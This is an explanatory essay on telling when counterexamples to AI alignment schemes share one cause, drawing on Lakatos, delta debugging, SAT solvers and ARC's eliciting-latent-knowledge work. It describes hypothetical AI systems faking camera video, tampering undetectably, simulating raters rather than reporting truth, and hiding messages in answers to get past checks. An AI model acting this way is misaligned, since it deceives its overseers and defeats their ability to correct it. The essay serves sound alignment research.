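# How to tell when separate counterexamples share one cause that defeats a whole class of alignment schemes

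## Counterexamples, patches and shared causes

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. In much of its theoretical work, someone proposes a scheme, a method for training or supervising an AI system, in enough detail that other people can test it on cases. Those people look for a counterexample, a real or imagined case in which everybody follows the scheme and the result is still bad. Usually the designer then adds a patch, a change that deals with that case, and the search begins again. After several rounds, the failures may be unrelated bugs that can be fixed one at a time, or they may all come from one faulty assumption. These two situations look much alike to people working on the scheme. But if the failures share a faulty assumption, the next patch will fail too, and so will any other scheme that relies on it.

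### The propose-and-refute loop

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this way of working in unusual detail in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. To do this, he alternates between thinking of a plausible scheme and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The story need not be likely, but it must not contradict anything he knows about the world. He rejects a scheme if he finds one such story, or if he can show that the scheme would leave its users unable to compete with people who build AI without it. This worst-case standard is demanding and contested. Christiano adopts it partly for speed, since thinking up one failure is often easier than finding out how a trained system behaves in practice.

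His own examples begin with human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras, learns to predict what they will show after any series of actions, and chooses the actions whose predicted video people rate highly. In the failure story, the AI's predictive model understands the world better than the raters do, so some plans would let the AI gain influence in ways the raters cannot see, then take over the cameras and show faked video that the raters like. The raters would score the faked video higher than video of any real outcome, so the AI picks one of these plans.

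An obvious remedy is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. A family of schemes does this, including iterated amplification, which splits a hard judgement into pieces that assisted humans can manage, and debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. In Christiano's story of how these schemes fail, the AI gets its model of the world from a huge automated search through candidate models, which nobody can split into pieces small enough for an assistant. The finished model predicts events off screen, such as what code is running on some computer, and the assistants cannot get that information. Designers who refuse to use the model fall behind competitors, but if they use it, the AI can hack the cameras again.

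The next scheme, imitative generalization, searches only among models that a human can understand, and selects one that looks plausible and predicts the data well. Suppose the AI models the world as atoms and reads the video directly off the simulated atoms. A human-readable model would also have to contain all those low-level facts. Adding statements about the things people care about would make it more complicated without improving its predictions, so nothing in the search would favor keeping them. Christiano then noticed that this counterexample was impossible as stated, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself. This temporarily rescued the scheme, but the same problem arises if the AI's model is simpler than atoms but still alien to people.

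In all these stories, people judge by what they can see and follow, while the facts that matter are in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues later made this a research problem of its own, called eliciting latent knowledge. People took time to notice the similarity. In the discussion under *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalls that people had been raising particular hard cases against iterated amplification since about 2016, such as translating between two languages with helpers who know only one of them, or reproducing a brilliant flash of insight. Shah thinks that Christiano's later argument about inaccessible information mostly states the same objection more clearly and more generally.

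When the loop stalls because every current scheme looks doomed and he has no new idea, Christiano goes back to the failure stories and adds detail, to see whether one is inconsistent or whether some reasonable assumption about the world would rule it out. If the stories hold up, he tries to unify them into an account of why alignment might be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition", alongside finding a scheme that nobody can break, because it would show where the fundamental difficulty lies and which extra assumptions any working approach would need. He put the chance of finding a scheme that survives at 25–50%, so failing to find one was a realistic prospect.

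### What people do with a counterexample

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the same loop in mathematics. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, stages a classroom argument about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. Count the vertices, edges and faces of a cube and you get V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The class conjectures that the answer is 2 for every polyhedron, and the teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

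1. Imagine the surface as thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total alone.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total again stays put. A single triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

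Then a student produces a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. Its total is 4.

One pupil wants to give up the conjecture. Another, Delta, denies that the hollow cube is a counterexample. He now defines a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The definition handles the hollow cube, but then somebody joins two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) along an edge, which makes one surface with a total of 3, and Delta has to add a clause about how many faces may meet at an edge. A classmate asks why he doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula. Another pupil accepts a star-shaped solid as a polyhedron but counts its faces differently. The total is −6 if its faces are counted as 12 stars, but 2 if they are counted as 60 small triangles.

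In the next instalment, Lakatos has Beta take the more honest approach of accepting the counterexamples and excluding them by name. Beta now says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels (a picture frame has one) or, after a reminder about the tetrahedra, "multiple structure". The teacher asks how he knows the list is complete. A real list of exceptions, published by Simon Lhuilier in 1812–13, was incomplete, though he and his editor seem to have thought otherwise. It lacked the joined tetrahedra, which another mathematician noticed twenty years later. Beta then retreats to convex solids, those without dents or holes. That may be safe, but it excludes many solids that obey the formula and doesn't explain why others don't.

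The teacher's answer is to go back to the proof and find which step fails. None of the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra, the picture frame or the star can be stretched flat after losing a face, so a single condition, that the solid can be flattened in this way, rules out all four. The condition also has a meaning apart from the proof, because it picks out the solids that could be inflated into a ball. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) considers that distinction worth having found.

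The class soon finds a case that the condition does not cover, a small cube standing on top of a larger one.

| Solid | V − E + F | Step that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 4 | Stretching flat |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 3 | Stretching flat |
| Picture frame | 0 | Stretching flat |
| Star-shaped solid with 12 faces | −6 | Stretching flat |
| Small cube on top of a larger cube | 3 | Cutting faces into triangles |

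The five counterexamples come from two faults. Four different wrong totals come from one broken step, and two solids with the same wrong total fail for different reasons, so sorting the cases by their totals would group them incorrectly.

It also matters to identify exactly which step fails. The proof fails for the stacked cubes because of the ring-shaped face around the foot of the small cube, where a diagonal from the inner edge to the outer one does not cut the face in two. Beta guesses instead that the proof needs triangular faces, but requiring them would exclude the ordinary cube, for which the formula is true. Downing (2019), in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, turns this into a rule that before blaming an assumption, one should check that it does not break down into smaller ones, only one of which the counterexample refutes.

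The teacher's method can also go wrong. A pupil offers a cylinder, with three faces, two circular edges, no vertices and a total of 1, and argues that it meets every condition as written. Alpha replies that everybody had understood the flattened surface to stay in one piece, and that each face must have a diagonal to cut along. In Lakatos, his classmates accuse him of inventing a "hidden" clause after each refutation, as Delta did. I think most readers will find the accusation fair. It suggests giving little credit to an assumption named to explain one failure until it also explains others.

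### Patch or diagnosis

In the case of the AI that hacks its cameras, a designer could install more cameras or penalise any plan that touches one. These are patches. Like Beta's exclusions, each removes a known bad case but leaves open how many others there are. To diagnose the counterexample, the designer would ask what the scheme assumed, for instance that a future which looks good to the raters on video is good. Stating that assumption tells the designer what a repair would have to change, though it does not itself repair anything. It also gives reason to question other schemes that make the same assumption, before anyone has found a counterexample to them.

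Christiano remarks in the discussion of *My research methodology* that no clean line separates big changes to an algorithm from a new algorithm. Counting patches therefore does little to show whether a scheme still relies on the faulty assumption. A long series of changes may remove that reliance, and a scheme with a new name may rely on the assumption as heavily as the old one did.

The mathematician Terence Tao has listed the steps by which people solve major problems, and the list shows how researchers reach such a diagnosis. It appears to come from his essay "Be sceptical of your own work", which *Rationality advice from Terry Tao* summarises as advice to distrust a problem that seems to solve itself. Method A solves an easy version of the problem, and then a few more. Eventually somebody realises that A relies on a property P, which holds in all the cases solved so far. Researchers conjecture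 that P always holds, but then find a family of cases in which it doesn't. They work on the simplest of these and also try to make A work without P. They stop trying to modify A and look for a different method, perhaps in another field, only when they have definitely traced several of A's failures to its reliance on P.

Tao's sequence distinguishes discovering that P is sometimes false from discovering that A cannot do without P. An example from Lakatos's classroom shows the difference. A pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube removes a face but no edges, which contradicts the third step of the proof. The cube still obeys the formula, but the step is wrong as stated, and the teacher starts to repair it by restricting which triangles may be removed. Similarly, showing that an alignment scheme assumes something false does not by itself show that the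 scheme fails, because a weaker assumption might be enough.

A good diagnosis also identifies where a scheme works. In Tao's story, researchers learn that a family of methods like A handles every case with a suitable version of P, and that some other family handles other cases.

### Cheap counterexamples

Recognizing when counterexamples share a cause has become more valuable because AI models now find counterexamples so well. In July 2026, a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the example is remarkably simple but was hard to find because the space of possible maps is enormous. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* notes that checking it was quick. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has observed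 that many of AI's most famous mathematical results are counterexamples, though The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* also quotes him as saying that models can prove difficult statements.

Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check the answer, whereas somebody has to judge whether a story about a misbehaving AI is plausible. Still, a designer can now ask a model for twenty ways a scheme might fail and get them within minutes. The designer then needs to find out whether those failures have separate causes or share one. Some advice for human collaborators also applies here. The essay *To prove a mathematical result, you need two people* divides the work between a Generator of ideas and a Refuter, and recommends that the Refuter look for errors that defeat the whole approach before looking for slips in single steps.

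### Three strengths of conclusion

A run of failures can support the conclusion that one scheme fails, that a whole class of schemes fails, or that the goal is unattainable. A single sound counterexample is enough to show that a scheme fails as stated. A class consists of all the schemes that rely on some assumption or use only some kind of information, so showing that it fails requires an argument that also covers the schemes nobody has tried. Showing that the goal is unattainable further requires showing that every way of pursuing it falls within the class. Twenty failed schemes do not establish either of the stronger conclusions if the people who proposed them were all thinking along the same lines.

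Tao (2024) gives an example of the difference. A graduate student was studying an arrangement of slabs by dividing space into cubes, following an earlier paper, and got stuck on technical trouble at the cubes' faces and corners. The cubes had nothing to do with the original problem, so Tao advised the student either to divide the space differently or to pretend for the time being that the boundary trouble was gone and continue until the more essential difficulties appeared. Someone with a failing alignment scheme can do the same by supposing that the patch works perfectly and checking whether the scheme then succeeds or runs into the same difficulty later.

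Christiano's second victory condition is meant to reach the strongest of these conclusions, but only about schemes that work in the worst case. An argument that no such scheme exists would not rule out a scheme that depends on some fact about how neural networks actually learn.

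## Finding the assumption that failed schemes have in common

Lakatos's pupils could find the step that broke because their teacher had written out the proof in numbered steps. Alignment schemes seldom come with such a list, so anyone who suspects that several of them fail for one reason has to write it first. Software engineers and logicians do similar work when a program crashes or a set of requirements turns out to be contradictory, and some of their methods are exact enough for a computer to carry out. Applied to alignment schemes, these methods suggest a procedure of five steps:

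1. State each counterexample exactly: what the scheme is, what the world is like, what the AI does and why that is bad.
2. Strip out every detail that the failure does not need.
3. List the assumptions under which the scheme would have worked.
4. Remove these assumptions one at a time until only those that clash with the story are left.
5. Repeat this for the other failed schemes, and look for the smallest set of assumptions whose falsity explains every failure.

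### Stripping a story down

An exact counterexample can still be short. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) leave most of a failure story vague, as mathematicians leave proofs informal, as long as they could fill in any part on request. If they try and cannot, they take it as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too much. They also note that most facts about an imagined world, such as who is president, don't affect whether a scheme works there.

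Programmers have automated finding which details matter. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, began with a crash of the Mozilla web browser after 95 user actions. Their program cut these to 3, and it cut 896 lines of a web page's code to the one line that caused the failure. Their method, delta debugging, removes large chunks of the input first, then smaller ones. It reruns the test after each cut and keeps the shorter input if the failure remains. It stops at what Zeller calls a 1-minimal test case, in which removing any single piece makes the failure disappear. A shorter failing input may still exist. For example, a crash might not depend on a pair of matching brackets, but removing only one bracket could make the program reject the file before it can crash. Removing pieces one by one would then leave both brackets in.

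People mostly use delta debugging on program inputs, but *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2025) describes it more broadly, as a way to isolate whichever changes cause a failure. To apply it to a failure story, one can cut details and check after each cut whether the scheme would still fail. In the story of the AI that hacks its cameras, the number of cameras can go, and so can the AI's reasons for wanting influence. The story still needs a plan that leads to video people like and a world they would hate, and the AI's search must be able to find such a plan. Two stories that looked different may turn out to be the same after these cuts.

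### Removing assumptions one at a time

A designer's argument that a scheme will work rests on assumptions. A counterexample describes a world in which the scheme fails, so the assumptions and the facts of that world cannot all be true together. Logicians call such a set of statements unsatisfiable, and they call an unsatisfiable subset minimal if removing any one statement would make it consistent. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes the usual way to find a minimal subset, called shrinking, which tries deleting each statement in turn and keeps the deletion if the remaining statements are still contradictory. A designer can hold the facts of the world fixed and shrink only the list of assumptions. The assumptions that remain form a conflict, meaning that they cannot all hold in that world. Downing's advice to split compound assumptions applies before shrinking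 starts, because shrinking cannot separate two claims that the designer wrote down as one.

If a scheme still fails after the designer deletes an assumption, that assumption has to stay deleted while the designer tests the others. In a story where the AI both fakes the video and bribes the raters, the scheme fails even without the assumption that the video is real, and also even without the assumption that the raters are honest. A designer who restores the first assumption before testing the second will wrongly conclude that neither is at fault. Keeping the deletions avoids this mistake, but the result then depends on the order. The assumption deleted first looks harmless and only the other seems to be at fault, although both are, because the story contains two separate conflicts. *Improving MUC extraction thanks to local search* (2013) gives an example of a set of constraints with three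 such minimal cores, and notes that different cores can share members. One round of deletions therefore finds one explanation of a failure, and there may be others.

Suppose that three schemes have failed, and that shrinking has produced the conflicts {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. Either A is false, which alone accounts for all three failures, or B, C and D are all false. No part of either explanation can be removed without leaving a failure unexplained. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general rule that the minimal sets whose removal restores consistency are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict.

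The explanation {A} is shorter than {B, C, D}, which is a good reason to investigate A first but does not prove that A is false. Testing a scheme that relies on A but none of the others would give better evidence. If that scheme works, the designer was wrong to blame A. The failures may also have no single explanation, as with the polyhedra, whose five failures came from two separate faults.

### Clause learning on a small example

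Modern SAT solvers make this kind of diagnosis automatically. A SAT solver is a program that tries to set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition is a clause, which joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or". An older type of solver guesses values and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it reverses its latest guess but keeps no record of why the attempt failed, so it can run into the same contradiction exponentially many times. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which turns each contradiction into a new clause.

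The course notes in the University of Washington's *CDCL* work through a problem with eight variables and six clauses, where ¬ stands for "not" and ∨ for "or":

- c1: ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x4
- c2: ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3
- c3: ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4
- c4: x4 ∨ x5 ∨ x6
- c5: ¬x5 ∨ x7
- c6: ¬x6 ∨ x7 ∨ ¬x8

The solver guesses that x1 is true, and nothing follows. It guesses that x8 is true, and again nothing follows. Then it guesses that x7 is false, and the clauses force one value after another:

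1. c5 makes x5 false.
2. c6 makes x6 false, because x7 is false and x8 is true.
3. c4 has only x4 left, so x4 is true.
4. c3 makes x3 false.
5. c1 makes x2 true.
6. c2 now has no true literal, which is a contradiction.

One correct explanation is that the three guesses cannot all be right. The solver finds a shorter explanation by working backwards from c2, the clause that failed. It failed partly because x2 was true, and c1 had forced x2 to be true. Merging c1 and c2 and cancelling x2 gives ¬x1 ∨ x3 ∨ ¬x4. The value of x3 came from c3, so the solver merges this result with c3 and cancels x3, which gives ¬x1 ∨ ¬x4. So x1 and x4 cannot both be true, whatever the values of the other six variables. The solver adds this new clause to its list, jumps back past the irrelevant guess about x8, and sets x4 to false.

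The shorter explanation rules out twice as many assignments. Eight variables have 2⁸ = 256 possible assignments. A clause of k literals is false only when all k are false, so it rules out a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all assignments. The clause made from the three guesses would rule out an eighth, or 32, while the learned clause rules out a quarter, or 64, after a single failure. These fractions can't simply be added, because clauses can overlap, and 16 assignments are ruled out by both. Ruling out a quarter of the assignments also doesn't settle whether the problem has a solution. This problem has one, with x4 false and x1, x2, x3, x5 and x7 true.

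The value of x4 followed from the guesses, and the contradiction followed from that value. Similarly, designers who make quite different choices may all create the same intermediate condition, and that condition may make their schemes fail. Someone who compared only the choices would miss it.

Slides from the University of Washington describe a learned clause as a summary of the conflict's root cause. That slightly overstates it, because one conflict can yield several clauses. In lecture notes from Aalto University, a single contradiction in another formula yields four, with between one and four literals. All four are correct, but the shortest rules out half of all assignments and the longest only a sixteenth. Every learned clause follows logically from the original ones, so adding it never removes a solution.

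The Aalto notes also include an example with no solution. In a formula with six variables, a to f, the solver learns from three contradictions that a or b must be true, then that a must be true, then that e must be true. The next contradiction appears before the solver has guessed anything. There is no guess to take back, so the solver can report that none of the 64 assignments works after learning from only three earlier contradictions.

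People who diagnose alignment schemes don't have a solver's complete list of clauses or its ability to check every deduction. They have to compile the list of assumptions themselves, and may leave out the one that matters. They also have to judge whether a failure story is possible.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, documented one such diagnosis in unusual detail. It concerned eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report the information it has, including things that people cannot see for themselves.

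In their standard example, Christiano and colleagues have the camera-watching AI from Christiano's first failure story guard a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI could fool the raters by putting a screen in front of the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. Its predictor could hardly predict the resulting video correctly without somehow representing the screen or the swap, but the raters see only the video.

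The obvious scheme is to attach a reporter to the predictor, a further component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in cases they cannot judge. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal variables and converts them into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator checks where the diamond is.
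- The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases people are right, so the two reporters agree. They disagree when the AI finds a trick that people cannot detect, because the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone and the human simulator that it is safe. Any mistakes in people's training answers make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so scores higher than the direct translator.

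Christiano and colleagues count a case as a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and in some sense knows better. They usually assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. They think it would be odd for a scheme to work on real models, which are messier, but fail on these simpler ones.

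The first proposed repairs improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct answers. But a reporter could simulate someone who checks for every trick that a human operator might think of. Alternatively, AI assistants could teach people more about the world so that they can label harder cases. The reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, and would still go wrong wherever the predictor understands something that they do not. This second counterexample assumes that the scheme must use only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. Without that limit, the assistants might keep teaching people until they caught up with the predictor.

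In all of these counterexamples, the reporter can learn to simulate whoever supplies the labels. ARC concluded that better data alone will probably not solve the problem. The training data would look the same whether people wanted the truth or a prediction of their own judgement, so the two goals can't be told apart from the data. Many impossibility theorems are built on indistinguishable situations like these.

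That leaves schemes that also score how the reporter computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues discuss several:

- Penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world, while the direct translator needs only a way to convert terms. But the human picture has a fixed size, and the predictor can grow. If it models the world in ever finer detail, down to molecules, atoms and fields, translation may become the more complicated task.
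- Penalise computation time. The human simulator has to reason through the human picture to answer even one question. That reasoning may be easy on the training questions, while the direct translator has to consult a vast number of the predictor's variables. The authors find this counterexample less convincing than the others, because someone might devise questions that make simulation expensive.
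- Penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors, as a human simulator would, since it needs only the video. A bad reporter can get round this by checking that it has the expected predictor and talking nonsense otherwise.
- Penalise answers that are inconsistent from one case to the next. A bad reporter may be able to work out which checks people can apply, and pass them.

### What 197 proposals ran into

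The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described. To help entrants, ARC listed the features of the world that its counterexamples relied on. The predictor may be arbitrarily larger than the human picture of the world, and direct translation may be arbitrarily complex and slow, while the human simulator's task is easy. Some tampering may look innocent to people, and it may be impossible for any experiment to reveal it afterwards. An entry had to work in a world with all these features at once, or show that they could not occur together.

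The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. ARC gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC grouped about 90% of the proposals into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. The entries converged more than ARC had expected, which affects how far they count as independent attempts.

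The table gives eight of the families. ARC supplied the counterexamples, and the last column states the assumption that each one contradicts.

| Family | Counterexample | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is happening in the world | The reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among worlds that fit the video | Only a reporter that reads the facts will give such varied answers |
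| Penalise reporters that help to predict people | The human simulator comes in a scrambled form that nobody can reuse | A human simulator is recognisable from the inside |
| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI | The reporter hides messages in its wording, or in answers that people cannot check | Truthful answers are the best way to pass on information |
| Require small changes in answers when the predictor's state changes little | The predictor stores sentences, and adding "not" to one of them changes everything | Nearby states of the predictor describe similar worlds |
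| Penalise reading many parts of the predictor | Fewer parts are enough to determine what people will believe than what is true | The truth takes less reading than people's beliefs |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor runs a human simulator and stores the result | The best summary preserves what the predictor knows |
| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter treats a tiny change in one spot as a code for the altered answer, and simulates a person told about it | The smallest change that alters an answer also alters the matching fact |
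| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor gains a new way of predicting, and adding a human simulator for it is cheaper than extending the translator | Translators can grow in small steps along with predictors |

### One cause or several

The obvious candidate for a shared cause is that the human simulator can be simpler and faster than the direct translator. To test this, we can suppose that the direct translator is always simpler and faster. Some of the failures would then disappear, because ARC's arguments about the random seed, the scrambled simulator and the series of reporters all depend on the simulator being simpler or faster. A plain penalty on complexity or computation time would also select the direct translator, so the more elaborate schemes would be unnecessary.

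But some of those schemes could still fail. A reward for being useful to a second AI favours any reporter that packs extra information into its wording, even if honest translation takes less computation. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, a requirement of continuity could favour the human simulator for reasons unrelated to computation. So the ease of computing a human simulation explains why people needed these schemes and why some of them fail, but hidden messages and discontinuous representations are separate causes of failure.

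The contest rules give some independent support for this. The list of features that an entry had to survive already included simulation that takes little compute. ARC judged that 32 entries, about a sixth of the total, survived the list, and defeating them took something that wasn't on it. To prevent hidden messages, many entrants proposed removing variations in wording and requiring consistent answers. ARC could defeat this repair only by assuming that a reporter could efficiently encode information in its choice among the possible worlds that fit the video. It called this a substantive further assumption, and said much the same about the counterexample to compression. The count of 32 is weak evidence by itself, though, because the judges admitted to many fuzzy decisions and slightly inconsistent standards.

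A broader diagnosis that would cover every row of the table is that some bad reporter scores better than the direct translator on whatever quantity the scheme rewards. This does hardly more than restate that the schemes fail, much like the suggestion in Lakatos's classroom to define a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula. It is still useful as a habit for finding counterexamples. ARC recommends that anyone trying to break a scheme assume that you "get what you train for" and ask what a model would do if it simply maximised its score.

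ARC learned more by comparing two of its own counterexamples. The earlier one concerns a scheme that penalises the reporter for relying on results the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the finished video, so the penalty should be larger for it. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a robber rigs the camera to show the diamond safe whatever happens, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. The predictor therefore determines that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that stops as soon as it has either answer will say that the diamond is safe.

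Contest entrants proposed penalising the reporter for how many of the predictor's activations (internal values) it reads. ARC replied that it sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true. It said these counterexamples were not technically the same but had "identical structure", and it was unsure whether such entries deserved a prize.

Each scheme penalizes the reporter for using some resource, in the hope that finding out what people will believe uses more of it than finding out what is true. The counterexample describes a case in which predicting their beliefs uses less. The resource is lateness in one scheme and the number of activations in the other, and the penalties on complexity and computation time follow the same pattern. Unlike the broader diagnosis, this one helps designers anticipate specific objections. Anyone who proposes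 to penalize memory use can expect a counterexample in which finding the truth takes more memory, and could answer it by proving that the truth always takes less.

Variations on the activation scheme ran into the same problem. If designers fix in advance which activations the reporter may read, a predictor that keeps an internal list of claims may store the relevant fact in a different place each time. The designers then have to let the reporter choose what to read, which brings back the original counterexample. If they instead show the reporter a random selection, nearly every selection large enough for translation may also be large enough for simulation.

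Counterexamples can have identical structure without sharing a cause. The continuity requirement also fits the pattern, with jumps in the answers as the resource. But the human simulator does better under that requirement because of how the predictor stores facts, so a proof that translation is always fast would not fix the scheme.

The failures of another group of proposals point to a cause outside the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* traces several schemes to the hopes that an extra sensor or experiment would expose tampering and that hidden tampering resembles tampering people can see. Extra sensors fail partly in the familiar way, because the reporter can predict their readings too and simulate a person who has seen them. The experiments fail for a different reason. The AI might have filled the room with tiny machines that fake the result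 of any test.

ARC also considers asking an AI for an experiment that reveals tampering, and counting a state as suspicious if a short one exists. The experiment must be short because a long one could produce the evidence by tampering afresh. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Simple tampering of 200 steps then takes only 10 steps to undo, so a short experiment would reveal it. Tampering of 10,100 steps takes 1,000 steps to undo, but an experiment could produce evidence of tampering in only 200 steps by doing some simple tampering of its own. The same is true in an untouched state, so the heavily tampered state looks no more suspicious. This argument holds whatever the reporter computes and however little computation it uses.

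The evidence therefore supports a few causes. The most important is that simulation takes little compute, because disproving this would make most of the elaborate schemes unnecessary. Showing that hidden messages are impossible would make only the schemes that reward usefulness work.

### What ARC did not prove

ARC did not prove, or claim to prove, that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible. It claims only that its failure stories are possible, and does not estimate how likely they are. Under ARC's worst-case standard, a possible failure is enough to reject a scheme, but it gives no reason to expect the scheme to fail on any particular model. Some of the stories may not even be possible. For example, the counterexample to compression needs an efficient way to approximate an ideal encoding, and ARC does not know whether one exists in general. ARC also did not prove that a single world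 could have all the features on its list, which is why contest entrants could win by showing that the features conflict.

An impossibility theorem would also need a definition of success. Success here depends on what the model knows, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have a formal definition of knowledge. They work with cases in which they think nobody would dispute that the model knew better. Those cases are enough to reject schemes one at a time, but they don't provide the general definition needed to prove that every scheme fails.

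Christiano and his co-authors took a hopeful view of the record. At first they thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. After several of their techniques had dealt with the simplest version of that difficulty, they doubted that there was a fundamental difficulty "rather than a slew of technical difficulties with particular approaches". If there was one, they thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. They wrote this before the contest, which produced new patches and new counterexamples but didn't settle the question.

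### Elicitation in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tested elicitation methods on real language models, where they can check the answers. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on questions that people can answer, in the hope that the training carries over to harder ones, as in ARC's obvious scheme. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct answers. One such method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. The results looked promising. In 2025, a method that chooses labels that are consistent and predict one another performed as well as training on correct labels, at least for small training sets.

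In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests were too easy. They built datasets with three complications: features that stand out more than truth does, training sets made up mostly of one kind of example, and questions with no definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three.

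To test conspicuous features, they gave models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the mark was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when the mark was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a change of tense. The result was clearer when the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, because every method except some ensembles produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched the truth.

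Canavan and colleagues offer a single explanation, that these methods find whatever feature is most salient to the model. This fits contrast-consistent search well, because any feature that differs between a statement and its negation can produce confident and opposite scores. But they infer salience largely from the pattern of errors. Until someone measures salience separately, the explanation may be as empty as the broad diagnosis of ARC's failures.

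When every training solution was wrong, contrast-consistent search did at least as well as on a balanced set, even though a standard preparation step should have removed the information about truth. It did much worse when every solution was right. If imbalance alone ruined the method, it would have failed in both cases, so imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

In a test closer to real use, the methods had to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. The score was the chance of ranking a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the political value judgements, which had no definite answer, the methods were about as confident as on the mathematics.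 Combining methods, or pooling many of them, helped only partly.

These experiments used Llama 3.1, a family of models from 2024, and left out methods that retrain the whole model, so stronger models or other methods might do better. They also tested whether existing methods find the truth in existing models, while ARC asked whether some method would find it in any model. Theoretical work continued too, and GreaterWrong's *eliciting latent knowledge* index lists a May 2025 post by David Matolcsi on obstacles in ARC's later research on estimating low probabilities.

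Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. People need unsupervised elicitation when they have no correct answers to check against, for example to detect an AI breaking the law in ways that humans would miss. In such cases, a method that had picked out the wrong feature could keep giving confident answers until something went badly wrong.

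## Proving that every scheme in a class fails

Proving that every scheme in a class fails takes a theorem, which is harder to obtain than another counterexample. The failure of 197 contest entries did not show that the 198th would fail too. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) make the same point about statistical methods. Finding a better method shows that the known ones can be beaten, but showing that they can't requires a proof about all possible methods.

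Anyone who wants to turn a suspected shared cause into a theorem has to fix four things:

1. Which schemes belong to the class, and whether they may use random choices or unlimited computation.
2. What information the schemes receive.
3. What counts as success.
4. Which situations may occur.

ARC's argument that better data alone will not elicit latent knowledge nearly has this form. The class contains every procedure that produces a reporter using only questions with correct human answers, however long the procedure runs. A procedure succeeds if it produces the reporter its designers want. The two situations give the same data, but in one the designers want the truth and in the other they want a prediction of human judgement.

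The result is narrow because it covers only schemes that use nothing but the data. The designers know which of the two they want, and they can build that knowledge into the procedure, as they hoped to do by penalising complexity or computation time. A scheme with such a penalty lies outside the class, so proving that it fails requires a separate argument.

### The lemma

The argument about ARC's data is a case of a general lemma. Suppose that two situations, A and B, give a scheme the same inputs or, if the inputs are random, the same probability of each input. Suppose also that no output is acceptable in both situations. If the scheme gives an acceptable output with probability a in A and probability b in B, then a + b ≤ 1.

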